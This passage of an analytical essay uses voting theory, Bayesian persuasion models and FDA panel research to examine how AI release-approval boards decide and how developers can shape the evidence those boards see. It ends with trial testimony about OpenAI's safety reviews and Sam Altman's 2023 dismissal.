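- If all four of the others have safe signals, the release passes whether or not the evaluator is honest.
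- If three of them do, honesty leads the public-interest member to veto a release that the evaluator wants. A false report of a safe signal gets the release through.
- If two or fewer do, the public-interest member vetoes the release either way.

Lying helps the evaluator in the second case and does no harm in the others. The same is true of the developer, the rival and the tester. The public-interest member should therefore expect all four to report safe signals whatever they have seen, and its veto leaves it with only its own evidence.

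Under majority rule, the four members who agree with each other have nothing to gain by lying, because they can pass the release without the fifth. The public-interest member might report a false warning to try to stop a release that has only three safe signals, so the others would have to discount its report, and the board would lose one member's evidence instead of four members'.

David Austen-Smith and Feddersen proved more generally in 2006 that debate under unanimity can reveal everything the members know only if they all know that they share the same preferences. Under majority rule, debate can sometimes be fully honest even when members are uncertain about each other's preferences. The example board was designed to include different interests, so it is very unlikely to meet the condition for full honesty under unanimity.

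A strict rule may still help when members have to gather evidence together instead of revealing what they already know. *Deliberating Collective Decisions*, by Chan, Lizzeri and colleagues, models a committee that keeps collecting information until enough members vote for one option. In the model, rules closer to unanimity lead to longer deliberation and more accurate decisions, and majority rule is more vulnerable to impatient members. On the example board, a developer that loses money every week of testing could end it under majority rule as soon as it had two allies. But Feddersen told Chen (2002), in *Judging the Jury Vote*, that unanimity doesn't seem to promote discussion "as well as some people have thought". Both views may be right, since a veto can force the board to run another test but can't make a member disclose what it already knows.

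### What people do in the laboratory

Serena Guarnaschelli, Richard McKelvey and Thomas Palfrey tested the jury model in 2000 with groups of three and six students. Each student privately saw a signal that was right 70% of the time, and the group then voted on which of two jars the signals came from. Under a unanimity rule with no discussion, the theory predicts that students whose signal points to "acquit" will vote to convict 31% of the time in groups of three and 65% of the time in groups of six. The students did so about a third of the time in groups of three and nearly half the time in groups of six.

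So people do vote strategically. But the groups made fewer wrongful convictions under unanimity than under majority rule, the opposite of what Feddersen and Pesendorfer predicted. People sometimes vote to acquit unexpectedly, and one such vote is enough to stop a unanimous conviction. A model in which participants respond to incentives but sometimes make mistakes could explain both the individual votes and the group results.

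In other sessions, the groups took a non-binding straw poll before voting. Most students revealed their signals honestly, even though nothing forced them to.

In a 2011 experiment, Jacob Goeree and Leeat Yariv let groups of nine chat freely before voting. Without discussion, simple majority, two-thirds majority and unanimity produced clearly different decisions. Discussion made the decisions much more alike and improved them under every rule. Participants mostly shared their signals truthfully with the whole group, even when their interests conflicted. This is encouraging for an approval board, although a company with a finished model has more reason to lie than students playing for small sums.

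In theory, Feddersen and Pesendorfer's predictions still hold when jurors vote one after another, but *Experimental Study of Strategic Voting* found that participants behaved significantly differently when they voted in sequence than when they voted at the same time.

### Five votes on one evaluation

Discussion can't add evidence that nobody has, and members who all read the same test report tend to vote alike. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Jury Theorems* (2021) explains that a secret ballot doesn't prevent this.

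Suppose the board has one evaluation, which points to the right answer 80% of the time, and each member independently interprets it correctly 90% of the time. A member is then right with probability 0.8 × 0.9 + 0.2 × 0.1 = 0.74. Five members with that accuracy would reach the right decision by majority vote 89% of the time if their errors were independent, but five members who share this evaluation do so only 79% of the time. Adding more members can't raise the board's accuracy above the evaluation's 80%.

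One way to measure the loss is to count how many independent opinions would be equally informative. If *r* is the correlation between any two members being right, the average of *n* opinions is as precise as the average of *n*/(1 + (*n* − 1)*r*) independent ones. Here *r* is 0.53, so five votes are about as informative as 1.6 independent opinions.

Commissioning more evaluations helps only if enough members use them. The figures below assume that the evaluations are independent and each 80% accurate, and that each member reads only one.

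| Number of evaluations | Members who read each | Board is right |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 5 | 79% |
| 2 | 3 and 2 | 79% |
| 3 | 2, 2 and 1 | 84% |
| 5 | 1 each | 89% |

The second evaluation doesn't improve the result, because the three members who read the first one usually outvote the other two. Showing both evaluations to the whole board would be more useful. They would disagree 32% of the time, which would be a good reason to order another test. When they agreed, they would be right 94% of the time.

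The jury theorem can be defended by treating members as independent given their shared evidence, but according to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy, this makes the theorem's other assumption, that members are competent, harder to defend. Members who are right 90% of the time when a report is accurate may be wrong 90% of the time when it is misleading. A larger group then does better on ordinary cases and worse on misleading ones. The encyclopedia still concludes that larger groups are usually more reliable if members are competent more often than not, but it rejects the idea that very large groups become infallible.

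#### Can a 5–0 vote be worse evidence than a 4–1 vote?

When members share one evaluation, a unanimous vote is much weaker evidence than it seems. In the example with one evaluation, all five members approve an unsafe model 12% of the time. Five independent members with the same accuracy would do so about 0.1% of the time.

Pressure on the members can have a similar effect. *When Consensus Acquits* considers judges who may have been captured, for example through bribes or threats. A unanimous verdict looks almost the same whether the judges honestly agree or have been captured, so a single dissent can make a conviction more credible. The Sanhedrin, the high court of ancient Judea, had a rule that acquitted a defendant if every judge voted to convict.

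The same can happen on the example board. Suppose members have independent signals that are right 70% of the time and vote sincerely, but there is a 5% chance that someone has made all five vote yes. If safe and unsafe models are equally common, a model is 80% likely to be safe after a 5–0 vote for release. After a 4–1 vote, it is 93% likely to be safe, because the dissent shows that nobody controlled all five votes. Without the possibility of capture, a model would be 99% likely to be safe after a 5–0 vote.

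### Voting in turn

Members can also make their votes less informative by copying each other. Suppose the five members vote aloud in turn under majority rule. Each uses their own signal and the earlier votes to choose the answer that looks more likely, and follows their own signal if the evidence is evenly balanced. If the first two members vote yes, the third should vote yes even if their own signal is a warning, because two safe signals outweigh one warning. The fourth and fifth learn nothing from the third vote, so they also vote yes.

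This *herding* raises the board's error rate only from 16% to 18%. But the vote is unanimous 58% of the time, compared with 17% when members vote simultaneously, and a 5–0 approval is right 84% of the time instead of 99%. The public would see much more agreement than the evidence justified.

#### US drug panels

The US Food and Drug Administration (FDA) asks panels of outside experts for advice on difficult drug applications but makes the final decision itself. Until 2007, panel members voted aloud in seating order. At a 1999 meeting about the painkiller Vioxx, the first member asked replied, "I was hoping I wouldn't be the first one". Since 2007, members have voted electronically at the same time and explained their votes afterwards.

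Newham and Midjord (2021), in *Do Expert Panelists Herd?*, used the change from sequential to simultaneous voting to measure herding in 10,466 votes on 813 questions between 1996 and 2014. Panels were unanimous on 48% of questions when members voted in turn and on 29% when they voted simultaneously. This drop alone doesn't prove herding, since the later applications might have been more divisive. The researchers therefore estimated a model of how members form their opinions, using the simultaneous votes to learn how members vote when they can't see each other's votes.

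They estimated that a member's own signal was wrong about 20% of the time and that about half of the members took earlier votes into account. This usually didn't change a member's vote, but about 9% of the sequential votes were the opposite of what the member would have chosen independently. Temporary members were more likely than regular ones to take earlier votes into account (55% versus 38%). A public-interest member who joins an approval board for a single decision might be similarly easy to sway.

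In Newham and Midjord's simulations, simultaneous voting led to more accurate assessments, especially when members' own information was poor. An approval board can have this advantage and still publish each member's vote once everyone has voted.

The voting procedure may also change what members say beforehand. *Incentivizing Information Exchange Within Groups* examined transcripts of 563 FDA panel meetings on drugs and medical devices from 1999 to 2016. After the panels switched to simultaneous voting, discussions covered a wider range of topics, quieter members spoke more, and members directed more of their questions to each other. Members who can't wait to see how their colleagues vote have more reason to ask them what they think. The wider discussions accounted for slightly more than half of the fall in unanimous votes, which suggests that herding was only part of the problem.

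The advice also seems to have improved. Of the new drugs that panels recommended and the FDA approved, 8.6% of those from before the change later left the market for safety or effectiveness reasons, compared with 3.4% of those from after it, though these were only six and five drugs. The share that later received the FDA's most serious warning fell from 33% to 9%, while panels recommended approval about as often as before. However, there was no comparison group that kept the old procedure, and problems with the older drugs have had more time to emerge.

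*Does Seating Location Impact Voting Behavior*, by contrast, reports that members of the FDA's panel for heart and circulatory devices were more likely to be in the minority if they spoke or voted later. Simple herding would make them less likely to be. But the study included only split votes, so it left out unanimous ones, where herding would have been most complete. Late speakers were also more often in the minority when everyone voted simultaneously. Switching to simultaneous voting may therefore not be enough if the same people always speak first.

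### Do larger boards do worse when the evidence is inconclusive?

A committee like the one in *AI 2027* may have to decide whether to slow down when the evidence of danger is real but weak. Some people see this as a reason to keep such committees small. If each member independently votes to slow down with probability 0.4, the chance of a majority for slowing down is 0.32 on a committee of five, but only 0.25 on a committee of eleven.

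The arithmetic is correct and appears in the last row of the table for Condorcet's theorem. But it assumes that the members respond to the evidence independently. If they all read the same report and reach the same view of it, the chance of slowing down is 0.4 on a board of any size.

The argument also assumes majority rule. Suppose each member votes to slow down with probability 0.4 when the danger is real and 0.1 when it isn't. Most members then miss a real danger, but a vote to slow down is still good evidence of one, and the board can use that evidence by letting less than a majority slow the work down.

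| Members | Votes needed to slow down | Slows down if the danger is real | Slows down if it is not |
|---|---|---|---|
| 5 | 3 | 32% | 1% |
| 11 | 6 | 25% | Less than 0.1% |
| 5 | 2 | 66% | 8% |
| 11 | 3 | 88% | 9% |
| 5 | 1 | 92% | 41% |
| 11 | 1 | 99.6% | 69% |

When three votes are enough to force a slowdown, the board of eleven detects far more real dangers than a board of five that needs two votes, with about the same rate of false alarms. The larger board does worse under majority rule only because that rule discards most of its extra information. Letting any single member force a slowdown would catch nearly every danger, but a board of eleven would also slow down in more than two thirds of the cases where there was no danger.

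Large boards can also be too cautious. *Over-Caution of Large Committees of Experts* uses FDA panels as an example to study members who care about both the committee's decision and whether they personally voted the right way. In a larger committee, each vote is less likely to be decisive, so members' concern about their own vote has more influence on how they vote.

Suppose a member with a safe signal fears blame for voting to release a model that turns out to be unsafe. Signals are again right 70% of the time, both errors are equally bad, and the board decides by majority. If the other members vote according to their own signals, the member's vote decides the outcome 26% of the time on a board of five and 10% of the time on a board of eleven. The member will still vote yes if the blame would hurt it less than 35% as much as a mistaken board decision on the board of five, or less than 14%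 as much on the board of eleven.

Fear of blame is also a reason to require unanimity. Breitmoser and Valasek, in *A rationale for unanimity in committees*, defend the rule against the usual finding that it combines members' information poorly. Their argument depends on members having a personal stake in how they vote. Suppose an honest discussion reveals three safe signals and two warnings, so the model is safe with a probability of 70%. If a member expects the other four to vote yes under majority rule, its own vote won't change the result, and even a slight fear of blame is a reason to vote no. If enough members reason this way, the release fails although they all want it. Under unanimity, each of them knows that a no vote would block the release, so a member will vote yes unless it would suffer at least a third more from the blame than from a wrong decision.

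## What if the developer controls the evidence?

Even a careful vote depends on what the members know, and most of the evidence about a new AI model comes from its developer. The developer built the model, ran the first tests and wrote the documents the board reads.

*Formal and Real Authority in Organizations* (Aghion and Tirole, 1997) distinguishes *formal authority*, the right to decide, from *real authority*, effective control over the decision. A principal with formal authority can always overrule a subordinate. But if the subordinate knows much more and the two want roughly similar things, the principal does better to approve the subordinate's recommendation than to guess.

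Suppose the board has a 20% chance of learning enough to choose the best release plan itself, and the developer has a 90% chance of finding a plan it likes. The board then makes its own choice 20% of the time and approves the developer's plan 72% of the time (0.8 × 0.9). In the other 8%, neither has a plan to propose. If the board's chance rose to 60% and the developer's stayed the same, the board would approve the developer's plan only 36% of the time.

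Boards learn less when they oversee too many projects or have to decide quickly. In Aghion and Tirole's model, the shorter a product's useful life, the less time the principal spends checking before it gives in. They mention company directors who get involved only once the annual report arrives, when it is too late to do anything but approve it. A developer whose model will be out of date within months can similarly press a board to decide quickly.

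Sharing the work among several members can make it less likely that anyone becomes informed. Suppose a member who puts in *E*² units of effort becomes informed with probability *E*, and one informed member is enough to inform the whole board. If the information is worth 1 unit of effort to a single decision-maker, that person chooses *E* = 0.5. If five members each get a fifth of the value, each chooses only about 0.07, and the chance that anyone is informed falls from 50% to 32%. It would be 68% if each member valued the information at 1, though each would still choose an *E* less than half the single decision-maker's.

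Aghion and Tirole warn that checking also has a drawback, because a subordinate who expects to be overruled has less reason to look for good plans. They make an exception for cases where everyone knows in advance which action is wrong, such as embezzlement. In those cases more checking improves behaviour, and hiding a failed safety test seems to be one of them.

In the paper's main model, approving an unchecked plan makes sense because the subordinate's favourite plan is never worse for the principal than doing nothing. That assumption doesn't hold for a dangerous AI model. A footnote describes a principal who knows that one option is harmful and approves nothing until the subordinate produces verifiable information that rules it out. So even an ignorant board can use its vote to demand evidence. How much it gets depends on whether the developer can lie, withhold results or choose the tests.

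### Claims and documents

*Cheap talk* is communication that the sender loses nothing by sending and the listener cannot check. *Strategic Information Transmission* (Crawford and Sobel, 1982) showed that a better-informed sender will in effect report only a range that contains the truth. The range can be narrower when the two sides want similar things.

Suppose a model needs between 0 and 12 months of safety work, with every length equally likely, and only the developer knows how much. The board wants to delay the release for exactly that long, and the developer wants a somewhat shorter delay. The table shows the most informative reports the board can believe.

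| How much earlier the developer wants the release | Ranges it can credibly report | Delay the board sets |
|---|---|---|
| Half a month | 0–6, 6–10 or 10–12 months | 3, 8 or 11 months |
| 2 months | 0–10 or 10–12 months | 5 or 11 months |
| 3 months or more | None | 6 months |

At each boundary, the developer must be indifferent between the two delays on offer. In the second row, a developer whose model needs 10 months of work wants an 8-month delay, which is three months from each of the delays on offer, 5 and 11 months. If the developer wants an immediate release whatever the risk, its claims convey no information, because it would make whichever claim got the model approved.

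Documents that the board can verify are more useful. Sanford Grossman and Paul Milgrom each studied this case in 1981. *Strategic Communication with Lying Costs* explains that in their models the sender can withhold information but cannot lie. Suppose a test gives safety scores from 1 to 5, all equally likely, with 5 the safest. If no developer published its score, the board would assume a 3, the average, so developers with a 4 or 5 would publish. The board would then expect unpublished scores to average 2, so a developer with a 3 would publish, and then one with a 2. Only a developer with a 1 has no reason to publish, so the board can infer that a silent developer has the worst score.

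Ronald Dye pointed out in 1985 that this reasoning fails if the board doesn't know whether the developer has any evidence. Suppose scores are equally likely to be anything from 0 to 100, and there is a probability *q* that the developer never ran the test. A developer with a score publishes it only if it is higher than the score the board would assume from silence, which gives this cutoff:

Cutoff = 100 × √*q* / (1 + √*q*)

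If *q* is 25%, developers hide every score below 33, and the board treats a silent developer's model as a 33 even if its true score is 2. If *q* is 1%, the cutoff falls to 9. A list of the tests the developer has run, even without results, would help the board a great deal, because once the board knows that a test took place, *q* is zero and the board can again treat silence as a sign of a bad score.

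### Choosing the test

A developer can publish every result truthfully and still influence the board by choosing which test to run. *Bayesian Persuasion* (Kamenica and Gentzkow, 2011) illustrates this with a prosecutor who designs an investigation and must report its outcome to a judge. If the paper's numbers are applied to a release, a model has a 30% chance of being safe, and the board approves it only if that chance is at least 50%. The board would reject the model without a test, and would approve 30% of such models with a perfect one.

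The developer's best test passes every safe model and some unsafe ones. If it passes a fraction *x* of unsafe models, the chance that a model is safe after passing is:

0.3 / (0.3 + 0.7*x*)

This equals 50% when *x* is 3/7. The test then passes 0.3 + 0.7 × 3/7 = 60% of all models. The board approves them, even though it knows that 70% of all models are unsafe and that the developer designed the test to win approval. Half of the approved models are unsafe. If both kinds of error are equally bad, the board does no better than if it rejected every model, since it is right 70% of the time either way.

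If the board requires a probability of safety *t* above 30%, the developer can get 0.3/*t* of its models approved.

| Chance of safety required | Unsafe models that pass | All models approved | Approved models that are unsafe |
|---|---|---|---|
| 50% | 43% | 60% | 50% |
| 75% | 14% | 40% | 25% |
| 90% | 5% | 33% | 10% |
| 99% | 0.4% | 30% | 1% |

A stricter board gets a better test, and it still approves all the safe models however strict it is. Real developers can't tune a test this precisely, but they can choose easier questions, less skilled attackers or a shorter testing period.

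The calculation assumes that the board knows how the test works and that the developer cannot falsify the result. Kamenica and Gentzkow compare these conditions with medical research, where leading journals require researchers to register a trial before enrolling anyone. They also prove that a sender can't gain more from any other form of communication, so 60% is the most the developer could achieve by controlling the information.

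*Persuasion via Weak Institutions* finds that reports are less persuasive when the body that issues them is weaker. If the developer has more than a 3/7 chance of secretly changing a fail to a pass, a pass can't convince a board that must be at least 50% sure a model is safe, so the board rejects every model. For a board that must be 90% sure, the limit is 1/21, or about 5%. A developer with a safe model therefore has its own reason to want a tester it can't influence.

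The models in Little (2023), an overview of research on persuasion, assume that listeners understand the speaker's strategy and update their beliefs correctly. A board that instead took a passing result at face value would approve more unsafe AI models than these figures imply.

### Which members does the developer need to persuade?

Suppose all five members of the example board see the same test. The developer always votes yes. To vote yes, the rival requires a 50% chance that the model is safe, the government tester 75%, the independent evaluator 90% and the public-interest member 99%. If approval takes three votes, the developer has to satisfy the government tester, so it designs a test where passing means a 75% chance of safety, and gets 40% of models approved. If approval takes four votes, it has to satisfy the evaluator, and if it takes five, the public-interest member.

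Unanimity blocks no safe models here, because the developer responds to a stricter rule by supplying better evidence. It blocked about half of them in the earlier example, where members had private signals and voted without talking. *Persuading Voters* (Alonso and Câmara, 2016) proves that every voter prefers unanimity to any lower quota if all voters rank the possible situations in the same order and would agree on the decision if they knew the truth. The advantage disappears if the developer has no better test to offer, because the stricter rule then only blocks releases.

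A board could try to get the same evidence by promising to reject any model without a fully informative test, but that promise is harder to enforce than a quota. Alonso and Câmara doubt that the board would keep it. Once a good but imperfect result arrived, a majority would want to approve the model, and the minority would struggle to prove in court that the test was inadequate.

Majority rule is riskier when members worry about different things. Alonso and Câmara give an example with three voters, two of whom must agree. A proposal will leave one voter better off by 1.1 and the other two worse off by 1 each, but nobody knows who will gain. Each voter expects to lose 0.3, so they all vote no. The proposer then designs a test that identifies one of the losers and reveals nothing else. The other two now each have an even chance of being the winner, so they expect to gain 0.05 and vote yes.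 The proposal passes every time, even though it leaves each voter worse off by 0.3 on average.

A developer could similarly design a test that reassures the tester and the evaluator about their own concerns but confirms the public-interest member's. Alonso and Câmara show that if a board would otherwise reject a proposal and needs *k* votes to approve it, at most *k* − 1 members can gain from a test the proposer designs. On the example board with a quota of three, at least three members would lose or gain nothing. If approval must be unanimous, no member loses on average, because each can refuse.

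*Modes of persuasion toward unanimous consent* (Bardhi and Guo, 2018) examines the unanimity rule more closely. If every member's interests depend on the same facts, the developer has to satisfy only the most demanding member, and the others benefit from that member's caution. If the members have different concerns and the developer has to test each one separately, it may give the most demanding members complete information about their own concerns. Their approval then reassures the most lenient members, who approve without any evidence about their own.

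### Briefing members separately

Private messages give the developer far more power under majority rule. Suppose a model has a 30% chance of being safe, each of the five members requires at least a 50% chance to approve it, and three votes are enough. The developer commits to a system of private recommendations. If the model is unsafe, the developer advises all five members to approve. If the model is safe, the developer usually does the same, but occasionally advises only three randomly chosen members to approve.

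A member advised to approve casts the deciding vote only if exactly two others vote yes. That happens only when the model is safe, so voting yes is right whenever the vote matters. Everyone follows the advice, so every model passes, including the 70% that are unsafe.

Bardhi and Guo prove that under any rule short of unanimity, a developer can guarantee approval if it can base each member's message on everything that affects the group, but not if each member's evidence concerns only that member's own question. *Persuading Voters in District-based Elections* (2020) gives an example with seven voters in which private messages always produce the four votes a candidate needs, while no public message gives that candidate any chance of winning.

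Private messages can reverse the usual advantage of a large group. In an example from *Social Media and Democracy* (2022), a designer who favours the worse of two alternatives sends messages to voters. A single voter still picks the better alternative about 30% of the time, while a large group voting by majority almost never does.

These schemes depend on members keeping their messages to themselves. If the five board members shared their messages and found that all of them had been advised to approve, they would learn almost nothing about the model and would reject it. The schemes also assume that members think carefully about when their votes matter, which people in laboratory experiments do only some of the time. An easy precaution would be a rule that any evidence sent to one member must go to all of them.

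#### The member whose opinion the others follow

A developer that can't bias the evidence may still be able to choose who sees it. *Consensus building* (Caillaud and Tirole, 2007) models a sponsor who decides which committee members receive a detailed report. Suppose reading the report lowers a member's payoff by 0.1, a good release raises it by 1, and a bad one lowers it by 1. A member with less than a 10% chance of benefiting won't read the report, and one with more than a 90% chance will vote yes without reading it. Anyone in between will read the report if the sponsor provides it. If the sponsor doesn't, those with at least a 50% chance will vote yes anyway.

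Suppose a release has a 95% chance of benefiting the developer on the example board, 45% for the tester, 30% for the evaluator, 8% for the public-interest member and 5% for the rival. Suppose also that any release that benefits one member benefits every member with a higher chance. With a quota of three, the developer needs the votes of the tester and the evaluator.

If the developer gives the report to the evaluator, the release passes 30% of the time. If it gives the report to the tester instead, the release passes 45% of the time. When the tester reads the report and supports the release, the evaluator's chance of benefiting rises to 0.30/0.45, or 67%, so the evaluator votes yes without reading it. The evaluator is the hardest to win over of the three members the developer needs, but the outcome depends on what the tester finds. Caillaud and Tirole call a member in the tester's position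 the *informational pivot*.

A tester that is too friendly leaves the developer worse off, because its support no longer sways the evaluator. If the tester's chance of benefiting were 65%, its support would raise the evaluator's chance only to 46%, which isn't enough. The developer would have to give the report to the evaluator instead, and the release would pass 30% of the time.

Adding a sceptic does not always make approval harder, either. The public-interest member would never read the report, so a developer that had to convince only that member would fail. But support from a colleague with a 15% chance of benefiting would raise the public-interest member's chance from 8% to 53%. The developer could then win over both, even though each was opposed at first.

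Caillaud and Tirole also show that a sponsor can gain by keeping members unsure about who has read the report. Suppose two members must both agree, each has a 40% chance of benefiting, and that chance rises to 80% if the other benefits. If the sponsor gives the report to one of them, the project is approved 40% of the time. If the sponsor secretly gives it to neither in three cases out of eight, each still votes yes in those cases, thinking it likely enough that the other has read it, and the approval rate rises to 62.5%. The members can prevent this by asking each other who has read the report before they vote.

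### Testing by outsiders

A tester with its own access to the model can improve the developer's evidence without running a test. Suppose the board's tester can establish for certain whether a model is safe, and the test costs a tenth of what the board would lose from a wrong decision. The test is then worth running unless the board is already at least 90% sure. A developer that expects this gets the most approvals by supplying evidence that makes the board 90% sure a model is safe. This gets 33% of models approved, compared with 60% if there were no threat of a test and 30% if the developer left the question to the tester.

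*Optimally Dictatorial Committees* (Akkar, 2025) takes this reasoning further. It finds that when a lobbyist supplies evidence and members can gather more at their own expense, the best simultaneous voting rule lets the most demanding member decide alone. No other rule approves more good policies, approves fewer bad ones or leaves members with lower research costs.

This argument against equal votes assumes a lobbyist who can produce any test at no cost and must publish the result. If no available test could make the public-interest member 99% sure that a frontier model is safe, that member would block every release. Giving one member the whole decision also leaves the board unprotected if someone captures that member.

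An imperfect outside test still helps. If it is free and right 80% of the time, a developer that designs its own test in response can get 43% of models approved. The board then makes the right decision in 80% of cases, up from 70%.

In 2026, government testers often lack the time or authority assumed in these calculations. Under the framework described earlier, for example, CAISI can't block a release and may run out of time to test the model. A developer that expects the government's test to be late or superficial has little reason to improve its own tests.

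CAISI's findings could still matter if other people act on them. The Trump administration got OpenAI to limit access to GPT-5.6 Sol without having a vote on any approval board, so a tester that can alert officials to a serious flaw may have considerable influence.

#### Who chooses the evaluator?

A developer that hires private evaluators can also show the board only a favourable report. Suppose each evaluator's test is right 80% of the time and a model starts with a 30% chance of being safe. If the developer hires one evaluator, a pass raises that chance to 63%. If it hires three, 49% of unsafe models will pass at least one test, so a favourable report means only a 47% chance that the model is safe. A board that requires 50% would still approve the model if it didn't know about the other two evaluators, because it would put the chance at 63%.

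Letting the board choose the evaluator would solve this, and so would requiring the developer to disclose every evaluation before it begins. The planned standards body would certify outside auditors, which could keep out incompetent ones. But Google, OpenAI and Anthropic would have a say in who may produce evidence about their own models. Certification alone also wouldn't stop a developer from hiring several auditors and hiding the unfavorable reports.

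### How can someone without a vote outweigh a member?

Suppose the developer always votes for its release, the rival always votes against, and the other three members follow the findings of an outside tester. If the tester reports that the model is safe, the release passes 4–1. If it reports a danger, the release fails 1–4. The outcome depends entirely on the tester's report, although the tester has no vote and no member is pivotal in either case.

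This influence lasts only while the members trust the tester. If it reported a danger in every model, they would stop listening, and it would have no veto, whereas a voting member who fails to persuade the others can still vote no.

An observer can also affect a decision by asking questions or telling the voting members what they have missed. At OpenAI, the safety committee's chair and Paul Christiano have no vote at the company's board meetings, but they can use what they learn there when they vote as committee members.

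People may tell an observer more than they would tell someone who can overrule them. In Aghion and Tirole's model, a subordinate helps a superior learn more only if the superior's preferred plan is good enough for the subordinate. Suppose the board's favourite plan is worth 30% as much to the developer as the developer's own favourite, and the developer has a 90% chance of finding its own. Then the developer does better to keep the board uninformed. If the board could only advise, the developer would lose nothing by sharing what it knew and might get useful suggestions.

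That advantage is probably small at OpenAI, because its observers also sit on the committee that can stop a release, which gives managers a reason to be guarded around them. The chair's right to receive the same information as the directors therefore matters more than an invitation to attend. But directors may also receive incomplete information, as OpenAI's directors did about some safety approvals.

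A right to documents can fill such gaps if it covers the original test results, the failed tests and the list of tests the developer planned. But Caillaud and Tirole note that someone required to share information can explain it carelessly or provide too much of it. A part-time member who receives thousands of pages a few days before a vote may rely on the developer's summary. An evaluator with a technical staff and several weeks to read the same pages could have more influence on the decision, even without a seat on the board.

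## What happened when AI companies' boards tried to decide?

Almost all of the public record on how boards decide about AI models concerns OpenAI, and much of it emerged in one lawsuit. Elon Musk, who co-founded OpenAI and later started the competitor xAI, sued in 2024, accusing the company and Sam Altman of betraying its nonprofit purpose. At the trial in Oakland, California, in spring 2026, former employees, executives and directors testified about how OpenAI's safety reviews worked in practice.

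Witnesses under oath can face prosecution for lying, so their accounts are stronger evidence than anonymous press reports. But the lawyers who chose the questions were trying to win a case. Axios' *Altman and Musk put AI trust on trial* (2026) reports that Musk's side used former colleagues' testimony to attack Altman's credibility. Bloomberg Government's *Altman Testifies About ‘Hair-Raising’ OpenAI Chat With Musk* reports that OpenAI argued the lawsuit was mainly an attempt to undermine a competitor.

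### Microsoft's test in India

In 2022 Microsoft tested an early version of GPT-4 in India, through its Bing search engine, before the joint Deployment Safety Board had reviewed the model. Rosie Campbell, who joined OpenAI's AGI readiness team in 2021 and left the company in 2024, described the incident in court. According to TechCrunch's *Elon Musk’s lawsuit is putting OpenAI’s safety record under the microscope*, Campbell did not think this model posed a huge risk, but she objected because OpenAI needed "to set strong precedents" while the stakes were still low.

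When The New York Times asked about the test in 2024, Microsoft first denied that it had used GPT-4. It then confirmed that Bing had mixed in some results from an early version of the model, and that the safety board had not reviewed the test beforehand.

The board never voted on this release. The rules required its approval before the release of any model above the companies' threshold, but Microsoft already had the model and could run it without a vote. Requiring more votes for approval would have made no difference. OpenAI could have kept control only by withholding the model until the board had voted, or by making Microsoft face a heavy penalty for an unapproved test.

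### Three features and one approval

The next episode is a journalist's reconstruction, not testimony. Keach Hagey's *The Optimist* (2025), a biography of Altman, reports that in the winter of 2022 Altman told OpenAI's directors that the joint board had approved three contested additions to GPT-4. Helen Toner, one of the directors, asked for the documents, which showed that the joint board had approved only one. Hagey also reports that the directors learned of the India test by chance, when an employee stopped one of them on the way out of a long board meeting.

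The documents show that the directors received wrong information, but not whether Altman knew it was wrong. An executive who oversees dozens of launches could confuse a feature under review with one that had passed, although the mistake favoured a faster release.

Toner had no vote on the joint board, and the directors discovered the problem without voting on anything. One request for paperwork let anyone check a claim that had been impossible to check before. Had nobody asked, the directors would have kept overseeing two unreviewed features as if a safety board had approved them, and their formal authority over the company would have been of little use.

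TechCrunch reports that Tasha McCauley, another director at the time, testified that Altman had not told the board about an earlier and much larger decision, the public launch of ChatGPT. If directors did not know about the launch, they could not ask for documents about it.

### A model that nearly skipped review

Mira Murati, then OpenAI's chief technology officer, testified that Altman told her the legal department had decided a new model did not need to go to the Deployment Safety Board. When a lawyer asked whether, as she understood it, Altman was telling the truth, she answered "No." *Mira Murati tells the court that she couldn't trust Sam Altman's words* (Peters, 2026) reports that she checked with Jason Kwon, who had joined OpenAI as its general counsel, and found that what Kwon was saying and what Altman was saying "were not the same thing." To be safe, she made sure the safety board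 reviewed the model.

Musk's lawyer Steven Molo gave a different account. He contended that Altman released GPT-4 Turbo without a safety review after falsely telling others that it didn't need one, according to Piedmont Exedra. If Molo and Murati meant the same model, which seems likely, they disagree about whether the review took place. Murati's account deserves more weight on that point because she was under oath and describing her own actions, while Molo was making claims he still had to prove. David Schizer, a former law school dean and an expert witness for Musk, said a board could not accept such conduct, but he was answering a hypothetical question based on Molo's account.

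Murati's testimony also has limits, because she now runs a competing company, Thinking Machines Lab, and the conflict between Altman and Kwon could have begun as a misunderstanding about legal advice. But she described a wider pattern. Khaleej Times' *In OpenAI trial, former technology chief says Altman sowed 'chaos,' distrust* quotes her concern about Altman "saying one thing to one person and completely the opposite to another person."

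The episode also helps to show who decides whether a model needs the joint board's approval, which the companies' descriptions of the board don't specify. In the conversation Murati described, both executives treated this as a question the legal department could settle. Lawyers without a seat on the board can therefore keep a model from reaching it, and so can anyone whose account of the lawyers' advice goes unchecked. Here the model reached the board because one executive distrusted what she had heard and was senior enough to act on her doubts. A more junior employee might have accepted the chief executive's word.

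### Four votes to dismiss Altman

On November 17, 2023, four of OpenAI's six directors dismissed Altman. They were Toner, McCauley, Adam D'Angelo and Ilya Sutskever, the company's chief scientist. The other two were Altman himself and Greg Brockman, the company's president. If the dismissal needed a majority of the whole board, it needed four votes, so any one of the four could have blocked it by withholding their vote.

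Those four votes were enough partly because the board had empty seats. Three other directors had left earlier in 2023, and the board had not replaced them. Sutskever testified that he had been thinking about his concerns with Altman's leadership for about a year, Bloomberg Government reports. For the first part of that year, the board had nine members, so he would have needed four allies instead of three.

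The board's membership was also in dispute. Toner had published a paper that implicitly criticised OpenAI's approach to safety, and according to TechCrunch's account of McCauley's testimony, Altman lied to another director by claiming McCauley wanted Toner removed. If Toner had left and the seat had stayed empty, the other three directors who voted to dismiss Altman would still have had a majority of three out of five. But if an ally of Altman had filled the seat, the vote would have been 3–3 and Altman would have kept the job.

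#### Why they did it

The board announced that Altman "was not consistently candid in his communications with the board". McCauley told the court that the directors doubted whether the information they received let them make informed decisions. Sutskever had written the board a 52-page memo accusing Altman of "a consistent pattern of lying". In *Under Threat of Perjury*, Harrison Dupré (2026) reports that Murati replied "Not always" when asked whether she had found Altman candid by the autumn of 2023. When The Verge asked Altman why the board had lost trust in him, he said that would be "a better question for them."

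According to Stokel-Walker, an independent review later found that a breakdown in trust, not concern about AI safety, had prompted the dismissal. But TechCrunch lists the India test among the warning signs that led to it. The two accounts can be reconciled. The directors may not have considered any particular model dangerous, but they depended on Altman to tell them which models the safety board had approved. Once they stopped believing him, they could no longer tell whether a model was dangerous.

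#### How it came undone

After the dismissal, the board consisted only of the four directors who had voted for it. Nobody who opposed the decision had a vote, but it lasted only four days.

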